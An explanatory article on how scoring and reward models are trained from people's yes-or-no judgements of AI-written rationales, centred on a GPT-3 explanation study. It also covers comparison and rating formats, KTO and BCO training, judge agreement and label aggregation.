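# Training models to score AI-written rationales from yes-or-no human judgements

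## Why people are asked to judge rationales instead of writing them

A rationale is a text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer. It may be a one-sentence explanation, a chain of reasoning steps or a whole mathematical proof. Language models produce rationales easily, but some are good and some are bad. To sort them, researchers train a second model, called a scoring model, to predict whether a person would accept a given rationale. They train it on acceptability judgements, which are people's yes-or-no answers when asked whether a rationale is acceptable.

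CommonsenseQA is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is "Where would there be an auditorium with only a single person speaking?", with the options theater, park, university campus, crowd and lights. The dataset lists university campus as correct. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 such questions together with the correct answers, and had it write a reason for each answer. They supplied the answers because in pilot studies they had found it very hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported.

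Paraphrased, one of GPT-3's explanations was that an auditorium is a large room for lectures, and one person speaking is probably lecturing. Another was that auditoriums at universities often host lectures and other events at which one person might speak. Both are sensible, but the first never mentions a university, which is what it should explain. Three crowdworkers judged each explanation. All three said yes to the second, and at least one said no to the first.

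A scoring model takes in the question, the answer and one explanation, and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that a human judge would say yes to the explanation. Suppose it gives the lecture text 0.4 and the campus text 0.8 (invented figures, since the study prints no scores for this item). The system would then show the user the campus text. The trained model chose the campus text in the study too, while GPT-3's own probabilities favoured the lecture text. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew this example at random from the cases where their model was right and GPT-3's probabilities favoured the wrong one, so it is not evidence of how often the method works.

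### One question, five candidates

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text on every run. Sampling draws the next token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so repeated runs on the same question can produce different candidate texts. Wiegreffe and colleagues collected five candidates per question, one greedy and four sampled. In each prompt, they put 8 to 24 worked examples before the question, with explanations they had written themselves.

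They did the same with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, false or neither. For example, if a dog is carrying an object in the snow, it is false that the dog is asleep in its dog house. GPT-3's greedy explanation was "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

The case for a scoring model rests on how often all three judges accepted GPT-3's explanations for 250 test items from each dataset. They all accepted the greedy explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of the SNLI items, but an individual sampled explanation only 25.1% and 11.3% of the time. However, all three accepted at least one of the five candidates for 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of the SNLI items. GPT-3 was already writing good rationales for many of the questions where its greedy text failed, but they had to be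 picked out from the other candidates.

The share of items with an acceptable rationale depends on how many of the three judges must say yes. If two are enough, the greedy text passes for 77.9% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.0% of SNLI items, and at least one of five candidates passes for 97.7% and 79.5%. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the judges are somewhat erratic and five texts give them five chances to agree on a yes. But the failures were not concentrated in a few hopeless questions. If the candidates had passed or failed independently of one another, about 83% of CommonsenseQA items and 58% of SNLI items would have had at least one candidate with three yeses, not far above the observed shares. Sampling more candidates therefore looks worthwhile, at least for CommonsenseQA.

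### What writing costs and what judging costs

Researchers used to seek good explanations by paying people to write them and then training a model to imitate the result. Crowdworkers wrote most datasets of free-text explanations (over 70%, by a count that Wiegreffe and colleagues cite), and the quality was often poor. In CoS-E, a set of crowd-written explanations for CommonsenseQA, the explanation for why applying for a job results in being employed is "being employed applying for job". For a question whose answer is that a cat can meow, the explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". A misspelled line about rivers that "flow trough valleys" recurs in the dataset, and GPT-3 reproduced it when given CoS-E entries as worked examples.

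Judging a rationale takes much less work than writing one. In the 2022 study, each worker saw a question, its answer and five explanations, and ticked the explanations that adequately explained the answer. Each task took 35 to 39 seconds and paid $0.20, or four cents a judgement. The CommonsenseQA training and validation data took 2,973 tasks, or just under $600 in pay. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report how long writing takes, so the size of the saving can only be inferred, but writing five decent explanations would almost certainly take longer than 39 seconds.

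Yes-or-no judgements are also easier to check than written rationales. Researchers can combine three people's votes into a more reliable label, which they can't do with three paragraphs. The researchers could use agreement statistics to find careless workers, discard their answers, and have someone else redo the items.

Judging a rationale instead of writing one saves less time as the texts get longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took only 455 seconds, so nearly all of that time must have gone into reading and comparing the responses. The time needed to judge a text ranges from very little for a one-sentence explanation to a great deal for a whole proof.

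This would not help if the model's best explanations were worse than those crowdworkers write. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore showed judges a crowd-written explanation beside one of GPT-3's and asked which was better. ECQA is a later and more careful set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and e-SNLI is a set of explanations for SNLI. Each cell gives the percentage of judgements for GPT-3's explanation, then the percentage for the crowd's. The rest were ties.

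| Crowd-written dataset | GPT-3 with crowd-written examples | GPT-3 with the researchers' examples | As before, with the scoring model choosing among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

Better examples in the prompt helped in every case. Choosing among five candidates helped considerably on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on SNLI, where fewer items had an acceptable candidate. The ECQA row somewhat overstates GPT-3's quality. ECQA's writers also had to argue against the wrong options, which the judges never saw, so part of each ECQA text must have looked superfluous. The judges' agreement on the 70.1% figure was also barely above chance. The CoS-E result is much more reliable, though CoS-E's rationales were easy to beat.

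These percentages describe only GPT-3 and the models that scored its explanations, all of which have long been superseded. People's judgements of rationales now help train and test reward models, whose scores are used to train or steer the model that writes the text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes some that score whole chains of reasoning, one at a time or in pairs. Experts also judge single reasoning steps and complete proofs.

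### Yes or no, which is better, or a mark out of five

The form that a judge fills in need not ask for a yes or a no. It could show the two auditorium texts side by side and ask which is better, or ask for a mark from 1 to 5. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and comparisons have a well-understood gap. The standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a number *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers text A to text B at

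P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so no value of *r* marks a text as acceptable. If GPT-3 had written two useless sentences about the auditorium, one of them would still have won. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a system which picks the top-scoring candidate can end up with the least bad of a bad lot. They let annotators reject every candidate. A text's score then becomes the log-odds that a person would choose it over rejecting them all, and a score above zero means the text is good enough for that question. Wiegreffe and colleagues had handled the problem in their forms. They included a "Both equally bad" button on the comparison form, and on the yes-or-no form they reminded judges that the number of acceptable explanations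 "may be none".

A yes-or-no form has the opposite limitation, since it cannot rank two texts that both pass. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five formats. With accept-or-reject verdicts, two or more responses tied for first place on 77–78% of prompts, so a system choosing the best response would have had to pick among them at random. A 1–5 scale left ties on 60–66% of prompts and a 0–100 scale on 40–47%. The judges mostly used multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, so it worked like a scale with about 7 to 12 evenly used levels. The researchers then trained 66 models on responses selected in various ways and found no detectable advantage for any format. They do not call the formats equivalent, because the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

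Results from AI judges may not hold for people, and studies with human judges are mixed on how much comparisons improve agreement. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts assess the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by marks from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for marks. One expert may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and comparisons avoid that problem. But the comparisons alone gave scores in arbitrary units, so the researchers needed the marks to fix the scale. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to pick the better of two translations. Agreement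 was only slightly higher than when translators marked the errors in each translation separately, though the work cost about a third less.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, chose yes-or-no judgements over comparisons. They wanted to know whether a chatbot's reply was reasonable, and annotators in a pilot struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The results are compatible if the best format depends on the quality being judged. Beauty comes in degrees, whereas a reply mostly either makes sense or doesn't. Explanations have something of both. The lecture text fails outright, but among explanations that do mention a university, some are plainly better than others.

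Ratings on a scale can express both how good each response is and how the responses rank. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected five-point ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people and trained models on either the full ratings or a version reduced to agree or disagree. Training on the full ratings cut toxicity about 22% more, but the reduced version also left out every neutral rating, so the difference could come from the finer scale or from the additional data. Ratings also depend on how responses are presented. In an experiment reported in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs, and the order of preference was inconsistent between the two settings in 58% of 500 comparisons.

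Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. They still see a use for it early on, when a comparison might well be between the two worst items in the pool. Quick yes-or-no judgements separate the good items from the bad, and comparisons then rank the good ones.

Ties are less of a problem for a trained scoring model. The ties that Gondara and colleagues counted arose because each AI judge returned only a verdict. They observe that the probability behind the verdict would have been nearly continuous, and a trained scoring model outputs such a probability. If the crowdworkers unanimously accept two explanations of the auditorium answer, the labels are identical, but the model may still score one explanation 0.7 and the other 0.9, because explanations like the second received more yeses among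 the thousands in its training data.

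## From a yes or no to a score: collecting the labels and training the model

A scoring model learns to predict judges' answers, so the instructions given to the judges affect its scores. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed judges the correct answer but not the four wrong options, and told them to pretend that the answer was right even if they disagreed. Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer, partly because of errors in the dataset and partly because its makers wanted wrong options that would make the questions hard. For example, a theater is a reasonable place to look for an auditorium, but the dataset's answer is "university campus". The researchers hid the wrong options so that judges would not mark down an explanation of "university campus" merely because they preferred "theater".

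Under this rule, every explanation in the scoring model's training data supports the answer listed as correct, so the model is never trained to reject a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

Judges were also told on the form to ignore small grammar and spelling mistakes, and sentences cut off because they were too long. An instruction marked as new was to accept an explanation if at least part of it was good enough, even if the rest was nonsense. A yes therefore means that the text contains an adequate explanation somewhere. This rule makes little difference for a single sentence, but it would be useless for a proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

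### Who judged, and what it cost

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to live in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and to have completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. They then took a paid exam ($2.25) of three practice tasks on the quality of CommonsenseQA explanations. Seventeen people took the first round, and they matched the researchers' own answers on between 5 and 14 of the 18 questions. The median, 11, became the pass mark. SNLI judges also had to score at least 7 out of 8 on a second paid exam ($1.25), which tested whether they understood the underlying task.

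This kind of screening keeps out people who click at random, but also people who read carefully and disagree with the researchers, so the judges who remain probably share some of the researchers' standards. Only 34 people judged the CommonsenseQA explanations for training and validation, and only 14 judged the SNLI ones. A model could learn the habits of 14 people, so Wiegreffe and colleagues collected a second set of SNLI test judgements from new workers. The model predicted these about as well as the first set.

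The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour. At four cents a judgement, collecting one judgement on each of 5,000 explanations costs $200, and collecting three on each costs $600. Amazon's fees and the exams are extra. Because the pass mark is set at the median, about half of the people who take the CommonsenseQA exam will fail it, so exam pay comes to around $4.50 per qualified judge. For 34 judges that is about $150, a noticeable part of the total cost for such a small dataset.

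### Training on the labels

The scoring model receives each explanation as one line of text:

`[question] answer: [answer]. explanation: [explanation]. Is this explanation good or bad?`

Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models, T5-Large and T0-3B, on such lines. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. T0-3B, the larger of the two, has about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had already been trained on many tasks phrased as plain instructions, so it is well suited to lines that end in a question. GPT-3, which wrote the explanations, had about 175 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as T0-3B.

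The researchers combined the three votes on each explanation into a single label *y*, which is 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The model outputs a probability *p* that the label is 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the explanations:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For an accepted explanation, only the first term counts, so the loss is −log p. For a rejected one, it is −log(1 − p). The loss is near zero when the model gives the human's label a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

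This loss also makes *p* usable as a score. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the explanations in some group, and a share *q* of them have the combined label 1. Its average loss on the group is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest exactly when p = q. If 70% of explanations of some kind have the combined label 1, a well-trained model therefore gives them a score of about 0.7. This need not be the chance that any one judge would say yes.

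This example uses the auditorium question again, with the lecture text at 0.4 and the campus text at 0.8, and adds three more candidates. All the figures and labels are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Candidate | Predicted probability | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture text | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Campus text | 0.80 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Third candidate | 0.65 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Fourth candidate | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
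| Fifth candidate | 0.30 | 1 | 1.20 |

The loss on the campus text is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If people had rejected it, the loss would have been −log 0.2, or 1.61. The system shows the user the campus text because its probability, 0.8, is the highest of the five. The model badly underrated the fifth candidate, but that doesn't affect the choice. Training penalises a wrong probability on any candidate, but the user sees only the top one, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better choices.

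Each example pushes the model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by an amount proportional to y − p, the label minus the predicted probability. This difference is +0.7 for the fifth candidate, −0.4 for the lecture text and +0.2 for the campus text. The model changes most where its prediction is furthest from the label, even if the label is wrong.

Of the 991 CommonsenseQA questions, the researchers used 900 for training and 91 for validation. They kept all five explanations of a question on the same side of the split. If four explanations of the auditorium answer were in the training set and the fifth in the validation set, the model could do well on the fifth by memorising that explanations for this question mostly pass. Its validation score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles new questions. The leak could also interfere with the rule for stopping training. T5-Large trained for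 up to 200 passes through the data, but stopped once the validation loss had failed to improve for ten passes. With leaked questions, that loss could keep falling while the model was only memorising.

The researchers trained each model five times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, and averaged the results. With only 4,500 training examples, a lucky seed can make a method look better than it is.

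### Other ways to compute the score

A scoring model need not have a decoder. A common design takes an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers *h*, and adds a classifier head, a single layer that computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits *w* and *b*, and often the encoder too, with the same cross-entropy loss. The list *h* can also come from the internal activations of a language model that writes text, as it does for the classifiers in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025).

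A language model that can answer questions doesn't need an extra layer at all. One can ask it whether a text is acceptable, tell it to answer only Yes or No, and compare the probabilities it gives the two words:

s = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives almost no probability to other words, *s* is the log-odds. The campus text's 0.8 becomes 1.39 and the lecture text's 0.4 becomes −0.41. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, but a given difference in probability changes *s* more near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about as much to *s* as moving from 0.50 to 0.67.

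The stretching matters when the score serves as a reward. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used *s* with GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reward were 1 or 0 and every response passed, none would be above average and the model being trained would learn nothing from that prompt. With *s*, small differences in the scoring model's confidence still separate the responses. In a simulation of GRPO's arithmetic, responses with *p* above 0.99 had 3.3 times the average influence on training when the reward was *s*, and 1.9 times when it was *p*. The extra influence helps if the scoring model's extreme confidence is justified, but otherwise it gives the scoring model's worst mistakes more effect on training.

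Reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry loss instead:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here *r_w* is the score of the preferred text and *r_l* the score of the other. With 1.39 for the campus text and −0.41 for the lecture text, the loss is 0.15. Yes-or-no labels can supply such pairs, because every accepted explanation counts as preferred to every rejected one for the same question. The five candidates above, three accepted and two rejected, make six pairs. But a question whose candidates were all accepted or all rejected makes no pairs, so this loss can't use its labels, although cross-entropy can.

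### Saying what the yes is about

The judges of the auditorium texts ticked a box without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues argue that such labels mix several standards in unknown proportions, so they train their scoring model to judge responses on one stated principle at a time, such as clarity of expression or accuracy of facts. They found no dataset labelled this way, so they made one from the written comments in HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public dataset of 40,821 samples. Each sample has a prompt and two responses, and up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response. They had a language model, DeepSeek V3, list the principles that each comment touched on, cite the supporting passage, and mark each principle as satisfied, unsatisfied or partly satisfied.

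This gave 1.2 million verdicts, and the researchers discarded most of them. They removed the partly satisfied ones (13.8%) because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. By far the strictest filter kept a principle only if each of the other people commenting on that response had raised one with nearly the same meaning. About 100,000 verdicts remained, or 33,000 after merging different people's verdicts on the same thing. They cover 1,414 principles. Three volunteers checked 126 verdicts against the original comments, and a majority of the three agreed with 88.9% of them, so perhaps one label in nine is wrong. A model also inferred these labels from written comments, which makes them less direct than yes-or-no answers given by people.

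Wang and colleagues compared models trained on the same prompts and responses but with different labels. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a scoring model can pick the better of two responses, judged mostly on correctness. The figures are percentages.

| Training labels | Principle at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley–Terry) | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
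| Yes or no on many principles | Accuracy of information throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes or no on many principles | Chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Replacing comparisons with a single yes or no gained only one to three points. Training on many principles helped further on RM-Bench, but on JudgeBench it helped further only when the researchers chose a principle for each category of question. For the reasoning questions they chose "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with reasoning, so some of the lead on JudgeBench may come from a lucky choice of wording. The evidence on RM-Bench is stronger. The Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, did better on the easy items (89.2 against 85.5) but far worse on the hard ones (64.2 against 80.5), where features such as length and style favour the wrong response.

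A version that reasons before answering reached 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, using about 20 times the training compute. The researchers used it as the reward model to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5. The Bradley–Terry model couldn't reason before scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

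### Labels from ordinary conversations

People also judge chatbots without being asked, by complaining, correcting errors or saying thanks. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model first classified 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Only 1% were positive, because people who get a good answer usually move on to their next request.

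To find more positive examples, the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign that the user was engaged and the response was therefore good. This is a reasonable guess, though people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral messages and kept 186,000 examples in four grades: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4).

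A grade is equivalent to three yes-or-no labels: is it above 1, above 2, above 3? The model estimates a probability for each, and the training loss is the sum of three cross-entropy losses. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10, the score is 2.75, which is the expected grade under these probabilities. The method uses the order of the grades without assuming that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction, although the score does space the grades equally.

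The larger of the two models, with eight billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older test, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of those eight models. Conversations therefore seem to be a good source of labels for training a model to tell substance from style, but this one doesn't beat conventional models on every test. After a simple rescaling, its confidence was fairly reliable. When it chose between two responses, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 8.8 points for one conventional reward model.

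Peng and colleagues also used the scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot. For each prompt, they took eight new responses and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as a training pair. The chatbot's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they chose the pairs using the same conventional reward model.

The number of people who gave the labels mattered too. When the researchers compared datasets of equal size, the model trained on data from ten times as many users did better. The 14 people who judged the SNLI explanations were a much less varied group.

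Some ordinary users, however, complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller model preferred a proper refusal in only 28.5% of the relevant RM-Bench items, compared with 90.4% with them. When the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer more often without the corrections (97.0%, compared with 72.0%), so the bad labels had mainly taught it to score refusals lower. Evidently, a few hundred labels can determine how a scoring model behaves in a narrow area if they all err in the same direction.

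### Training the writer directly

Yes-or-no labels can also train the model that writes the text directly, without a scoring model. This requires access to the writing model's parameters, which Wiegreffe and colleagues did not have because they used GPT-3 through OpenAI's online interface. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024, *KTO*) named it after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

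KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. For a prompt *x* and a text *t*, let

r = log [P_model(t | x) / P_frozen(t | x)].

This is positive if training has made the text more likely. The loss is

λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for an accepted text, and

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a rejected one.

The reference point *z₀* measures how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy. To estimate it with little compute, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the text that belongs to another prompt, average *r* over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. An accepted text has to become more likely relative to *z₀*, so making everything in the batch more likely does little to reduce the loss. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight the accepted and rejected texts. If rejected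 texts outnumber accepted ones by ten to one, they recommend weighting the accepted ones 10 to 15 times as heavily.

Cross-entropy changes the model most on the examples where it is most wrong. The KTO loss is flat at both ends, so an accepted text to which the model now assigns a very low probability has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but also prevents it from learning from good texts that are merely difficult. In one experiment, replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, which keeps training the model on such examples, cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 42.5%.

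The usual alternative is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of texts, with βr as the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Most of their yes-or-no labels came from splitting preference pairs into one accepted and one rejected text, which is not how real yes-or-no data arises. They therefore ran a test with one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's responses beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time and DPO's 60.0%, with a margin of error of almost four points on each. The difference is too small to show that KTO is better, but the test shows that KTO can learn without pairs. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the accepted texts.

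Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Their alternative, BCO, returns to cross-entropy, with βr in place of the log-odds. They proved that the cross-entropy losses on an accepted and a rejected text always add up to more than the DPO loss on the pair, so reducing their sum also limits the DPO loss. For example, if we treat the log-odds of the auditorium texts as rewards, the cross-entropy losses are 0.22 and 0.51, which add up to 0.73, while the DPO loss on the pair is 0.15.

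The bound is loose, and Jung and colleagues tighten it by subtracting a constant δ from every reward. They set δ halfway between the average reward for accepted texts and the average for rejected ones. For the two auditorium texts, this lowers the sum only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, but in their experiments it raised the method's performance to roughly DPO's level.

BCO also deals with a problem that affects any collection of yes-or-no labels. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most of the accepted texts will be about writing and most of the rejected ones about code, and the model may learn to tell the topics apart instead of the good texts from the bad. BCO trains a small classifier to guess from the prompt alone whether an example came from the accepted or the rejected set, and multiplies the loss on each rejected text by the odds that its prompt came from the accepted set. A rejected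 text gets a weight of 4 if its prompt looks 80% likely to belong to the accepted set, and a weight of 1/4 if it looks 20% likely. The same problem could arise with rationales, since most of the yeses go to rationales for easy questions.

KTO and the classifier head are more similar than they look. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* applies the KTO formula to a model whose only output is a yes or a no. In that setting, r − z₀ becomes (1 − p) log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of a yes. This is the log-odds multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p rises. KTO is then close to ordinary cross-entropy training, with less weight on cases the model already predicts with confidence.

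Later work has extended these methods to other kinds of model and feedback. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which don't write one token after another. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's past texts as accepted. Much of what other people's texts contain would suit this user too, so the method treats them as an unlabelled mixture rather than as rejected, and subtracts an estimate of the shared part from the penalty. It outperformed both KTO and BCO at imitating individual users' writing.

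*ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO in an assistant that runs on the user's device and suggests queries. It treats a click as a yes and no click as a no. A missing click is only weak evidence of a no, because the user may not have noticed the suggestion. Each example therefore gets two weights, one based on the user's behaviour and one on the suggestion's usefulness to the system. Training uses the larger weight for a clicked suggestion and the smaller for an ignored one, so the model receives a strong penalty for an ignored suggestion only when both weights are large.

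## When judges disagree

Three judges voted on every explanation in the 2022 study, and they split on half of the CommonsenseQA explanations used for training. The usual measure of agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

If every explanation has the same number of yes-or-no votes, the observed disagreement D_o is the chance that two votes on the same explanation differ. The expected disagreement D_e is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 if the judges never disagree, and 0 if votes on the same explanation differ as often as votes drawn at random from the dataset.

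Suppose three judges vote on four explanations, which get three, three, one and zero yeses. Each explanation has three pairs of votes, for a total of 12. Only the third explanation divides the judges, and two of its pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is D_o = 2/12 = 0.167. There are seven yeses and five noes, so the expected disagreement is D_e = (2 × 7 × 5) / (12 × 11) = 0.530, and alpha is 0.69. Now suppose the four explanations get three, three, three and two yeses. Two of the 12 pairs differ, as before, but with 11 yeses and one no, D_e is also 0.167. Alpha is therefore 0, because people who clicked yes almost every time without reading would be expected to agree just as often.

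In the CommonsenseQA training data, two votes on the same explanation differ 34% of the time, and two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset differ 50% of the time. For SNLI the figures are 21% and 43%. Alpha is therefore 0.32 for CommonsenseQA and 0.50 for SNLI, both far from full agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues report 0.32 and 0.51 for the training and validation data together, 0.40 for the CommonsenseQA test set, and 0.50 and 0.47 for two sets of SNLI test judgements. A footnote in their paper gives 0.39 for all the SNLI judgements, which is lower than for any of the parts. The vote counts support the higher figures, so the footnote is probably a mistake.

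### Removing judges who disagree

Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded a judge's answers if the judge had worked implausibly fast or if removing those answers raised alpha substantially. Speed is a fairly direct sign of carelessness, but the alpha rule, like the entry exam, can also exclude careful judges who apply a different standard. A strict judge might reject the lecture text because it never mentions a university, while other judges make the connection themselves. Removing the strict judge raises alpha, but the labels then represent a narrower range of opinion. The published alphas also describe only the judges who were kept.

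*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such filters work. The researchers needed data in which the spammers were already known, and found only two suitable datasets among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked people by average agreement with everyone else, and by two more elaborate scores, and removed those at the bottom.

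On the harmful-language data, removing the 2–4% of participants who agreed least with the others identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody. On the survey data, no filter did better than removing nobody. Every method moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine participants when it removed more than about 5% of people. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random, and someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people quite often.

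The acceptability form is open to this kind of spam. Judges ticked the explanations they accepted, so a blank form counted as five no votes. In the SNLI training data, 69% of votes were no. A worker who submitted only blank forms would therefore have agreed with 69% of the other votes, not far below the 79% agreement between actual judges. The entry exams and the check on working time probably caught most such workers, but screening by alpha alone might have missed them while flagging a judge who accepted unusually many explanations.

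### Turning three votes into one label

These are the votes on the 4,500 training explanations for each dataset, with the labels that different rules would produce.

| | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No yes votes | 932 | 2,372 |
| One yes | 1,078 | 805 |
| Two yeses | 1,194 | 621 |
| Three yeses | 1,296 | 702 |
| Acceptable by majority | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| Acceptable by unanimity | 28.8% | 15.6% |
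| One random vote contradicts the majority | 16.8% | 10.6% |

The choice of rule roughly halves or doubles the number of acceptable explanations. The last row is calculated from the split votes. One judge disagreed with the other two on 2,272 CommonsenseQA explanations, so a vote picked at random from the three would be the dissenting one a third of the time. If the majority is right, this would give about 757 wrong labels out of 4,500. The figure for SNLI would be about 475. These errors would matter more among the yes labels, which are scarcer. The majority would have rejected nearly one in five of the SNLI explanations that a single random vote labelled acceptable.

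Wiegreffe and colleagues trained two versions of T0-3B, the larger of their two scoring models, one on majority labels and the other on a single random vote per explanation. They tested both against the unanimous standard, which counts an explanation as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. Selection accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model's top-scoring candidate was an accepted explanation. Average precision measures how well the scores rank accepted explanations above rejected ones across the whole test set, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

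| Test set | Selection accuracy: one vote | Selection accuracy: majority | Average precision: one vote | Average precision: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| SNLI | 38.5 | 38.7 | 48.5 | 47.6 |
| SNLI, new judges | 36.2 | 35.0 | 52.8 | 49.5 |

Majority labels cost three times as much but helped only a little on CommonsenseQA and not at all on SNLI. The CommonsenseQA gains are also uncertain. Average precision rose by 4.2 points, but the two averages have standard errors of 2.7 and 1.5 points. With T5-Large, the smaller scoring model, selection accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 55.4% with or without majority labels.

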